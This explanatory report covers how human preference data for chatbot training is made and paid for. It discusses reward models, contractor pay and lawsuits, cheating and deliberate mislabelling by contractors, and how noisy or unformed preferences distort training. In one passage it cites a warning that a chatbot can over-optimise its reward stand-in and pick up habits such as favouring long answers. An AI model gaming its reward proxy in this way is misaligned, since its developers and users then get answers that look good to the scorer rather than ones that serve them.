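# How people who produce AI feedback data are paid, and whether music royalties offer a better model

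## How human feedback data is made and paid for

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge and write answers, and train the chatbots on the results. Some people compare two answers to the same question and record which is better. Others write good answers for the chatbot to imitate, or draft the criteria that other people or AI systems will use to grade answers. Anyone paid for this work is a contributor. Contributors who rate answers are annotators, and those who write answers are demonstrators.

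A contributor who is paid once for a finished task earns nothing more, even if the work stays useful for years. Many songwriters keep earning as other people use their songs, through payments from a collecting society (an organisation that licenses many rights holders' works together). Whether that difference matters for AI training depends on what contributors produce and how much of its quality a buyer can see.

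### From one prompt to a trained chatbot

A language model is first trained to predict text, so it tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The raw Llama 3.1 405B model supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, known as post-training, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of post-training that relies most directly on people's judgements.

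Another of Lambert's examples shows how a single prompt moves through the process. A user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The model produces two answers. One bluntly tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests one practice run now, and advises the user to choose a point or two that the audience should remember. A contributor reads both with the company's instructions at hand and picks the warmer one. The resulting record, a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, is a preference label. If several contributors judge the same pair, the company has to combine their choices, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists this step separately because it determines what happens to disagreements.

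Training calls for far more judgements than people could supply one at a time, so the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number. The usual bridge between such numbers and people's choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe it as a prevalent choice for reward models. If the warm answer has score *a* and the blunt answer has score *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the warm one is

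$$P(\text{warm preferred}) = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Suppose that early in training the reward model scores the warm answer at 0.5 and the blunt one at 1.0. The formula then gives the warm answer a 38% chance of being chosen, yet the contributor chose it. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, so here it is about 0.97, and training adjusts the two scores to reduce it. Once the warm answer scores 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5, the probability rises to 73% and the penalty falls to about 0.31. The scores are adjusted most when a label contradicts a confident prediction, which is useful if the label records a considered judgement and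 harmful if somebody clicked at random.

In the last stage, the chatbot writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some developers leave out the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labelled pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. With either method, the chatbot learns from a stand-in for what people want. Lambert warns that it can over-optimise that stand-in, and that habits such as a preference for long answers pass easily from the labels into the finished model.

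### What people make, and what AI now makes in their place

A preference label only marks which of two answers is better. A demonstration is a text for the model to imitate word by word, such as a reply to the nervous speaker that a contributor wrote from scratch. A rubric is a set of written grading criteria. For the same prompt, it might require that the answer acknowledge the worry, offer something the user can do tonight, and stay short. An AI system can then check any number of new answers against the rubric, so one careful hour of a contributor's time may shape thousands of training signals, while a preference label covers a single pair.

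AI systems have replaced people in some of this work more than in other parts. According to Lambert, they have largely taken over writing demonstrations, because strong models now write better answers at scale than most people can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Academic comparisons find that AI-generated preference labels perform about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as an advantage worth protecting. Developers also still need people to build the tests and correct answers they use to measure models.

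Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, while AI feedback costs less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared what a fixed budget buys in human and synthetic data. They estimated $1.30 per human label, based on an earlier project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples, and one to two cents per synthetic label. They then trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on each kind of data. At every matched budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did as well as human data or better. At $13,000, human data overtook the best synthetic result on general helpfulness for two of the three models, but it did not catch up on summarising text at any budget tested.

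Small models and a single synthetic pipeline limit how widely that result applies. An AI judge also decided which answers won, although it agreed with human readers about as often as those readers agreed with each other. The gains from synthetic data leveled off early, while human data kept improving the models as the budget grew. Still, it is fairly clear that human labels have to offer buyers something that one-cent labels lack, and hasty human labels may well not do so.

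Recent company documents show that human and AI-generated data go into the same models. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company reports using synthetic data from other models and also hiring workers, through data work platforms, for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Developers also publish summaries of their training data under the European Union's AI Act:

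- OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with data that vendors and experienced professionals made to represent real office work.
- Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, includes human-preference data, synthetic data from Gemini 3 models, and some data directly from Google's workforce.
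- Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning without specifying whether people or models expressed the preferences. It also mentions feedback that users give through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, for which nobody receives a wage.

None of these companies discloses what share of its feedback comes from humans rather than AI. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found a growing reliance on model-generated data. He also found little information on how the companies select and train their annotators, and he objects that recent silence about how human feedback is collected hides the labour behind it.

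The Chinese developer DeepSeek is more specific about its method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping the conventional reward model, which outputs one score and needs extensive human labelling. For tasks without an easily checked answer, DeepSeek instead prepares training data with rubrics and has the model itself judge the answers. It reports strong results from "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 models too, though they are often only partly documented. If others follow DeepSeek, companies will buy fewer human judgements and rely more on each one.

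### Forms of payment

Buyers usually pay contributors through a vendor. Lambert describes a typical small contract as worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on long instructions that cover many corner cases. The buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones, and hopes the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never makes it into a final model. Whatever the contract price, the vendor can pay its workers in several ways.

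| Form of payment | How it works | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | A fixed sum for each hour of work | Time on the job, whatever the person does with it |
| Piece rate | A fixed payment for each completed task | Speed |
| Quota | A minimum number of tasks in a set time, as a condition of pay or further work | Reaching the number |
| Performance-based bonus | An extra payment that depends on a measure of the work's quality | Whatever the measure picks up |
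| Buyout | A single payment, after which the contributor has no further claim | Delivering the work, regardless of its later value |
| Royalty | A payment that recurs when someone uses or sells the work again | Work that stays in demand |

These payment arrangements can overlap, because wages, piece rates, quotas and bonuses determine what a person earns for doing the work, while a buyout or a royalty determines whether the person has any claim afterwards. For example, a piece rate with no later claim is also a buyout.

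A piece rate can give contributors a strong reason to hurry. If a vendor passed on the full $1.30 per label that Banerjee and colleagues assume, a contributor who spent four minutes on each comparison would earn $19.50 an hour. One who glanced at the two answers for a minute would earn $78 an hour, as long as nobody noticed. An hourly wage removes that reason to hurry, but it pays the same whether contributors read closely or waste time.

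### The care a buyer cannot see

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to do something on its behalf but cannot fully observe how hard the agent tries. Liu and colleagues apply the idea to preference labels. In their model, a company offers a contract, and the annotator then chooses how much care to take, knowing that more care requires more effort. The company receives a label either way. The record of the choice between the warm answer and the blunt one doesn't show whether the annotator weighed the two, picked the longer one, or asked a chatbot, as some contractors now do.

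This problem is milder in many jobs because the buyer can inspect the product. If someone mislabels a photograph of a cat as a dog, for example, another person can point out the error. But preference labels often have no correct answer to check against. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, "Two reasonable annotators may disagree." Waiting to see how the chatbot turns out doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues observe that a finished model's performance is a late and noisy signal that mixes many annotators' work. If the model disappoints, the laboratory learns something about the batch of labels but very little about any one annotator.

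Comparing contributors' judgments is an unreliable way to identify careless ones, because careful people often disagree too. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that when two of its researchers judged the same 50 pairs of answers under the same instructions, they agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summaries. The sample is small, but Anthropic reported a similar figure, 63%, for its own helpfulness data in 2022. Someone who flips a coin will match a colleague about half the time. Over 20 shared comparisons, that person has roughly a one-in-eight chance of matching at least 13 times. A careful contributor whose true rate of agreement is 63% will fall short of 13 almost half the time. A vendor that dismissed people on so little evidence would lose many careful contributors.

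What the company wants from its contributors also matters. Coyne distinguishes between cases that companies tend to treat as the same. Sometimes annotators stand in for the designers and should answer as they would, so it makes sense to test them against answers the designers have written. Sometimes they supply evidence about a fact, and agreement among them suggests that their answers reflect it. But where annotators represent the public's varied tastes, or have been given the authority to decide how the system should behave, disagreement may be what the company asked for, and a bonus for agreement would pay people to hide their own views.

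Liu and colleagues analyse two simple contracts, one with two levels of pay and one in which pay rises with measured quality. They prove that both approach the result a company could get if it could observe care directly, provided that it checks enough labels. The proof depends on a measure that changes when a contributor tries harder. Any bonus needs such a measure, and so does a royalty, since a payment that recurs with use will encourage care only if careful work earns more of it. The remaining questions are which payments have in practice led people to take care when nobody was watching, and whether a continuing share of the proceeds, as in music, would do so better than a single fee.

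## Contractors who rate chatbots: pay and cheating in 2025 and 2026

The intermediaries between AI companies and contributors set the rates, time the work and decide when it ends. Three large ones are Mercor, which supplies people to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta; Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI; and Surge AI. All three treat contributors as independent contractors rather than employees, and contributors have sued all three over this. Much of what outsiders know about the trade comes from those lawsuits, and from leaked documents, interviews and job advertisements.

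### How a rating task works

In September 2026, Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described a project in which OpenAI has hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies. Cox, a reporter for the news site 404 Media, saw the instruction guides, the rating system and some of the prompts. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and then goes through three steps:

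1. Read the user's prompt, which may be a whole conversation. The dashboard leaves out the username, but sometimes adds a summary of what the user has used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they may live.
2. Summarise what the user seems to want.
3. Rate and critique a set of replies that ChatGPT generated.

According to the guides, good replies are accurate, helpful, clear and suitably warm. Contractors also check for flattery and for replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as a person.

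Reviewers can use the summary and the critique to check whether a contractor read the prompt, since both are hard to write without reading it, but a chatbot can write them in seconds.

Some contractors therefore check other contractors' work. A week after the first article, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quoted from their instructions. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and work submitted very quickly, and must judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. They may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because the detectors are unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. If they suspect somebody, they must not explain why, since people who know the signs can hide them. This is a sensible precaution against cheating, but it also prevents honest contractors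 who write like a chatbot from finding out what to change.

The method also works only on prose, because a reviewer may recognise a chatbot's phrasing in a critique but can't distinguish a score copied from a chatbot from any other score by looking at it.

Longer contributions are easier to check. Handshake, another intermediary, has contractors write realistic work assignments for ChatGPT, such as a request for a payroll spreadsheet for musicians hired by a theatre. Business News Orange County (2026) describes two rounds of review at Handshake, one of them by an expert in the relevant industry, followed by a third at OpenAI. An expert can judge whether a payroll request is realistic, but has no similar standard for checking a contractor's preference between two acceptable answers.

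### Screenshots, timers and time limits

Mercor interviews applicants with an AI system called Melvin and monitors them with software called Insightful, according to Ben's Bites' *How AI training company Mercor, valued at $10B in 2025*, which summarises an investigation by The Verge. A contractor guide on aitrainer.work says that Insightful takes screenshots at random intervals while the timer runs, and tracks keyboard and mouse activity. Mercor uses the results to verify the hours people bill. The screenshots would show if someone was watching a film, but not if they picked the longer answer every time or consulted a chatbot on a phone.

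Mercor holds a new contractor's first payout for seven days. Projects also have weekly caps on hours. On its help page, Mercor tells contractors who are "offboarded unexpectedly" to email support with the project's name and their last working day.

Time plays a larger role in Outlier's system. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews that two reporters conducted with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Outlier's contractors described a timer, made by Hubstaff, that they pause even to go to the toilet. Tasks come with a time allowance. Contractors who need longer can abandon the task or continue at a reduced rate, and on some projects those who also run out of overtime receive nothing. One teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document, fixed one of two errors that the system had flagged, and ran out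 of time before finding the other.

Suppose that such a project pays $15 an hour, allows one hour for a task, and then pays half rate for at most 30 more minutes. A contributor earns $15 for finishing in an hour and $18.75 for taking the full 90 minutes, which works out to $12.50 an hour, but nothing for taking 91 minutes. Someone who finishes in 40 minutes earns $10, and comes out ahead only if another task is waiting. This apparent hourly wage therefore encourages people to use all the allowed time and then stop, whatever state the work is in. Someone who notices a possible factual error in the 88th minute has good reason to ignore it, because running past 90 minutes would forfeit all pay for the task.

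Contributors also lose time to unpaid training before the paid work starts. John, a British man whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed, did 36 hours of paid work for Outlier over three months and 12 hours of unpaid training. Counting the training, his $15 an hour came to $11.25, below the British minimum wage. A contributor in India earned between $20 and $30 for about three days of comparing pairs of model answers, but received none of it after his account was suspended for an unspecified breach of policy. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions.

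### Advertised rates and actual earnings

The rates in job advertisements look much better. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks the platforms' public job boards, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. For the same broad field, platforms' median rates differ by a factor of four to ten:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Ratio |
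|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10.0 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 |
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 |

Platforms hire in different countries, which explains some of these gaps but not all of them. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform still advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the typical kind of work. For people who try to provoke bad behaviour from models, for example, the median is $50 at Mercor and $150 at its rival AfterQuery. Some individual offers are higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

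Contractors can't tell from an advertised rate how many hours they will get. In late 2025 Mercor said its average rate was $90 an hour. At about the same time, according to Business Insider, the company said it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day. That comes to roughly $50 per contractor per day, or a little over half an hour's work at the average rate. Most of the 30,000 must have had few hours or none on a typical day, or have earned far less than the average rate.

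More than 5,000 people worked on Musen, a Mercor project for Meta, at its peak, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. They analysed videos for platforms such as Instagram and Facebook, and some of them ranked the output of different models. They earned $21 an hour and expected the project to last until the end of 2025, although it often stopped and restarted. On November 11 Mercor told them that it was over because of "project scope changes", then offered them places on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour. *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reported that one contractor who accepted said the tasks were nearly identical. Two others who received the offer told Business Insider that the work looked similar.

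Mercor's head of communications called the claims "inaccurate" and didn't elaborate. The chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the job descriptions had made clear that Musen was temporary. The email offering Nova promised steadier work, which contractors with irregular hours might reasonably have valued. Still, the cut was almost a quarter of their hourly pay. If a comparison takes four minutes, the cut reduces the wage cost of a label from $1.40 to $1.07, near the bottom of Lambert's range for the cost of human labels.

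*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America's Alphabet branch and the campaign group TechEquity, also describes unpaid waiting. It draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. The median respondent earned $15 an hour and had 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone with the median wage and paid hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would effectively earn $11.76 an hour.

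Many of the surveyed workers get an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those who do felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Some 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had inadequate training. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics among its complaints. Josh Dzieza came across the same complaint in his investigation for The Verge, and in an extract in Longreads he describes each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Contributors who don't know what a metric rewards can't respond to it the way a buyer would like.

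A union has an interest in findings like these, and the 160 respondents, who reported their own hours and wages, are a small part of a large and varied workforce. But other workers describe the same pressures. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's account of a woman who rated answers for Google and whose time allowed per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, and she began to doubt the quality of her work.

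### Lawsuits over employment status

American employees have rights that independent contractors lack, including a minimum wage and overtime pay, and the distinction also affects whether people can bargain collectively. Steve McKinney, who had worked for Scale AI, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024, alleging that it had misclassified him and others like him as independent contractors. According to the complaint, as summarised in Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), Scale promised $25 to $40 an hour, but its software reduced or refused payment when projects ran past their time limits.

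Scale disputed the claims but settled before trial, without admitting liability. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by a law firm that represents employees, describes the terms. The $12.5 million fund covers everyone who worked as a contributor for Scale, for Smart Ecosystem or through the staffing firm HireArt while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. The court granted preliminary approval, after which class members can normally object before a judge makes a final decision. Contributors elsewhere get nothing from the fund, and because the case settled, no judge has ruled on whether the contributors were employees.

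California decides such cases with the ABC test, which presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade of the same kind. McKinney's complaint concentrated on the first two conditions. It described pay cuts for slow work, transfers to lower-paying projects without notice, and software that took periodic screenshots.

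A company that can't see how much care its contributors take can use screenshots and time limits to control them, but in California these controls also help to show that the contributors are employees. An intermediary could hire contributors as employees and monitor them openly, or it could monitor them less and pay for results, which requires some way of measuring how good a label is.

Surge AI faces a similar case, filed in May 2025 in the same San Francisco court. The plaintiffs allege that Surge misclassified workers, paid some of them less than the minimum wage, and didn't pay for overtime or training. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the plaintiffs, sets out these claims in *AI Taskers and Trainers*.

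The case against Mercor is at an earlier stage. White v. Mercor.io Corporation, a proposed class action, began in a federal court in Texas on May 8, 2026. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports the plaintiff's claim that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, according to *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026). Granting that request would move the case to a private arbitrator without deciding whether the workers were independent contractors.

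### Chatbots, random clicks and sabotage

For his second article, Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. Two of the three said people had lost their positions for using AI. One said this happens "all the time" and that using AI is the surest way to get thrown out quickly. In Slack channels where contractors ask each other for advice, people often post work and ask whether AI wrote it. One contractor told Cox that "usually the answer is yes."

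One contractor admitted doing it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor had wanted "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit contributors from using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

This evidence doesn't show what share of contractors cheat. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, and one of Cox's sources said that in a group of thousands there are "tons" who have been caught. In a group of ten thousand, "tons" could mean a hundred people (1%) or a thousand (10%). Reviewers also miss some cheats and probably accuse some honest people, so even a full list of dismissals wouldn't give the true rate.

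There is even less evidence of random clicking and sabotage, all of it from one anonymous person. This fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox of two habits: ignoring the answers and choosing at random, which adds noise to the preference labels, and picking the worst answer on purpose, which pushes a reward model in the wrong direction. The contractor wanted to damage the models, had felt guilty about the work at first, and wasn't sure that it made much difference when hundreds of other people were rating too. It isn't known how many contractors do the same.

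Neither of these contractors mentioned how they were paid when explaining what they did. One was bored and struggling, and the other objected to the work. Better pay might have made the first more careful, but a bonus or a royalty would probably do little to someone who wants the model to fail, except give them a reason to stay. Hidden test questions could catch some saboteurs and provide a basis for bonuses, but they only work where one answer is plainly better.

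The way contributors are paid makes it worthwhile to use a chatbot. It saves effort when they earn an hourly wage, and it also protects their pay when tasks have a time limit. The risk of dismissal deters people mainly if they expect the job to last. Someone who may lose the project next week anyway, as thousands did on Musen, or who expects to do the same tasks for $5 less, has less to lose by cheating. This is an inference from the incentives, and Cox's contractors didn't describe it this way.

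Employees who manage contractors also have opportunities to cheat. A former Mercor employee told Gazetteer SF that a 23-year-old colleague ran a project that required PhD-level expertise in computer science, and had his father do most of it. The former employee said the colleague also often paid the project's contractors through the payment app Venmo and recorded the money as "special bonuses". Mercor said its founders hadn't known about this practice. If the allegation is right, the bonuses in Mercor's records from that time don't reliably show who did good work.

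### What is known about the quality of the labels

The best-documented failure is an older one at Scale AI. From March 2023 to April 2024, Scale ran a program called Bulba Experts to help train Google's AI, which it meant to staff with specialists. According to internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., the program was flooded with "spam" instead. Futurism reported that this spam was gibberish, false information and GPT-generated reasoning, and that the people who submitted it often still got paid.

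It is less clear whether any of the spam reached Google. According to ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), Scale's spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. Both accounts could be true, since the documents concern the spam that Scale noticed, and a filter that catches gibberish may let through a fluent but careless answer.

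The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is weaker on whether time pressure makes ratings worse. It shows that intermediaries impose time limits, that many contributors find them too short, and that Mercor removes people for using AI. The Communications Workers of America concludes that workers' lack of control leads to "higher-risk AI systems". That may well be right, since someone with 15 minutes to check 500 words of claims will check fewer than someone with 30. But the union asked workers whether they had enough time and training, and didn't examine their labels. Rushed workers may still choose the better answer, particularly when the difference is large, and some may not bother to check the claims even when they have plenty of time.

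Measuring the effect of pay on label quality would mean checking labels from people on different pay terms against a trusted standard, such as experts' careful judgements of the same pairs. None of these reports, leaks or complaints contains such a comparison. The high rates for lawyers and physicists don't show the effect either, because they mostly reflect scarce knowledge. A lawyer on $400 an hour may write better legal answers than a generalist on $16 without taking any more care.

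Mercor and Meta may have the data for a rough test of whether lower pay reduces accuracy. When contractors moved from Musen to Nova, some apparently did much the same tasks for 24% less. If both projects included comparisons with known answers, Mercor could compare these contractors' accuracy before and after the move. The result would be hard to interpret because the people who accepted $16 may differ from those who left, some of them were angry, and Nova's hours were supposed to be steadier. It would also only concern the level of pay, since both projects paid by the hour. Testing whether piece rates, bonuses or a share of later income lead to better work would require assigning people to them at random.

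## What careless and unformed answers do to preference data

A contractor who chooses between two answers at random, as one of Cox's sources described doing, still picks the better one about half the time. Liu and colleagues build this into a simple model of careless labelling. For each pair of answers, there is a probability *e* that the annotator judges it properly. Otherwise the annotator in effect flips a coin. If careful people would prefer the first answer at a rate *p*, then it wins in the data at the rate

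$$q = e\,p + \frac{1-e}{2}$$

Suppose 90% of careful people would prefer the warm answer to the nervous speaker over the blunt one, and annotators judge carefully 60% of the time and choose at random otherwise. The careful judgements give the warm answer 54% of all labels (0.6 × 0.9), and the random choices give it half of the remaining 40%, or 20%. The warm answer therefore wins 74% of the labels instead of 90%.

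The reward model has to turn that percentage into a gap between two scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap equals the log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). Careful labels would produce a gap of 2.20, and the actual labels produce 1.05. The warm answer still comes out ahead, but by about half as much as it should. The clearest preferences suffer most:

| Careful people who prefer the answer | Its share of labels when *e* = 0.6 | Score gap from careful labels | Score gap from actual labels |
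|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Coin flips give even the worst answer at least 20% of the labels, so the gap can never exceed 1.39. An answer that nearly everyone would reject therefore looks only slightly worse than one that most people would reject.

A buyer who knew *e* could reverse the distortion by subtracting the coin flips' 0.20 from 0.74 and dividing by 0.6, which gives 0.9 again. But each label would still be less informative. To be equally sure which of two closely matched answers people prefer, the buyer would need 1/*e*², or about 2.8, times as many labels from someone who judges properly 60% of the time as from someone who always does.

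The correction also assumes that *e* is the same for every task. *CleanRM* (2026) objects that feedback noise differs from one sample to the next, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports more noise on complex and ambiguous prompts. Uneven care can change which qualities a chatbot is trained to favour. Suppose 90% of careful people prefer the more accurate of two answers, and 80% prefer the friendlier of two. Careful labels give accuracy the larger gap, 2.20 against 1.39. But checking facts takes more work than noticing friendliness. If annotators check facts only 60% of the time and otherwise choose at random, the gap for accuracy falls to 1.05, below the gap for friendliness. Training would then favour the friendlier answer where the two qualities conflict.

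### How much noise training can absorb

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) comes close to testing the coin-flip model. The researchers replaced some of the labels in a training set with random ones, trained reward models on the result, and ran them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

| Labels replaced at random | Equivalent *e* | Accuracy on RewardBench |
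|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 84.3% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 80.4% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 75.7% |
| 100% | 0 | 53.2% |

Making half the labels meaningless lowered accuracy on RewardBench by less than nine percentage points. That fits the model, since coin flips shrink the gaps between scores without reversing them, and RewardBench checks only which score is higher, not by how much.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured how noise in preference data affects models trained for summarising and dialogue. It defines noise as the share of labels that are wrong. Random labels are right half the time, so 30% noise is equivalent to labelling 60% of the data at random. Below 30% noise, adding ten points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise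 but did harm at 50%, where the labels contained no information.

Contributors would therefore have to be careless most of the time before training broke down. Estimates differ on whether real datasets come near that point. *Optimal Transport* estimates noise at 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset, and at 39% in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons from Anthropic. Random choices are wrong half the time, so if they alone had produced 39% wrong labels, annotators would have chosen at random 78% of the time, which is hard to believe. The estimate more likely includes a good deal of honest disagreement, particularly as Anthropic reported only 63% agreement on its helpfulness data.

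Cleaning the data seems to help. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores, which made up 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a set of summaries. Models trained on the altered labels improved more than models trained on the originals. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) also got better results from a filtered part of HH-RLHF than from the whole. So the conflicting labels probably included more mistakes than sound judgements. But a conflicting label can also reflect an unusual opinion that somebody had thought about, and reversing it makes that person appear to hold the opposite view.

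### Ratings that change when the answer doesn't

The coin-flip model assumes that a careful annotator has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, drawing on survey research that goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, Converse found that many people gave practically unrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart. He called these non-attitudes, answers from people who had no opinion. Psychologists later described constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. An answer can also be a measurement artifact, which occurs when someone misreads the task or the scale.

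To tell these apart from settled preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks:

| Check | What the researcher does | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Shows the same item again later | No real opinion |
| Wording | Asks for the same thing in different words | An opinion formed on the spot |
| Order | Swaps the positions of the answers | A shortcut, such as picking the first |
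| Related items | Asks about the same value in several ways | No coherent position |

None of these checks detects people who understand the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both can answer consistently. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will also pass a repeat test.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the time check to PRISM. To collect this dataset, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants wrote their own prompts, saw up to four answers side by side, and rated each with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. In 44 cases, the same person gave identical answers from the same model scores at least 15 points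 apart. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a real but unsettled opinion. These proportions are weak evidence about preference data in general, because the sample contains only people who had already changed their ratings. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers counted a case as a non-attitude largely when they couldn't think of a reason to care about the content, so it isn't surprising that they put all 18 greetings and similar exchanges in that category.

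PRISM's design suggests other explanations. The same greeting may deserve 100 beside three poor replies and much less beside three better ones. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider makes a person's own ratings noisier. A participant who keeps typing "Hello" in a study that asks for conversations about values and controversies may just want to finish.

### Reworded requests and the 18.6%

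For the wording check, Ghafouri and colleagues used ratings from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 100 people $15 an hour to rate 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a participant's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to another version of it.

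Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains this, because Li and colleagues had excluded eight people who failed attention checks, and the remaining participants easily separated obviously harmful prompts from harmless ones. But the checks were fairly weak. Participants had to give a rating within a set range, such as 40 to 60, on each of three checks. Someone who moved the slider at random on 40% of items would pass all three about a third of the time. Participants also worked quickly, with the median participant taking 65 minutes for 150 prompts, 60 other questions and a short break, or about 18 seconds per item.

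Comparing the three pairs gives stronger evidence. Only 5% of participants gave ratings more than 30 points apart to the two prompts about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 22% for the two about finding security flaws in an app and 24% for the two about the reactor. The same people rated all three pairs in the same session, so random clicking at a steady rate can't explain most of the difference. Participants may have had no settled view on the technical prompts, or may not have known what boron does in a reactor. They may also have seen a difference that the researchers missed, since on average they rated one reactor request 15 points more harmful than the other.

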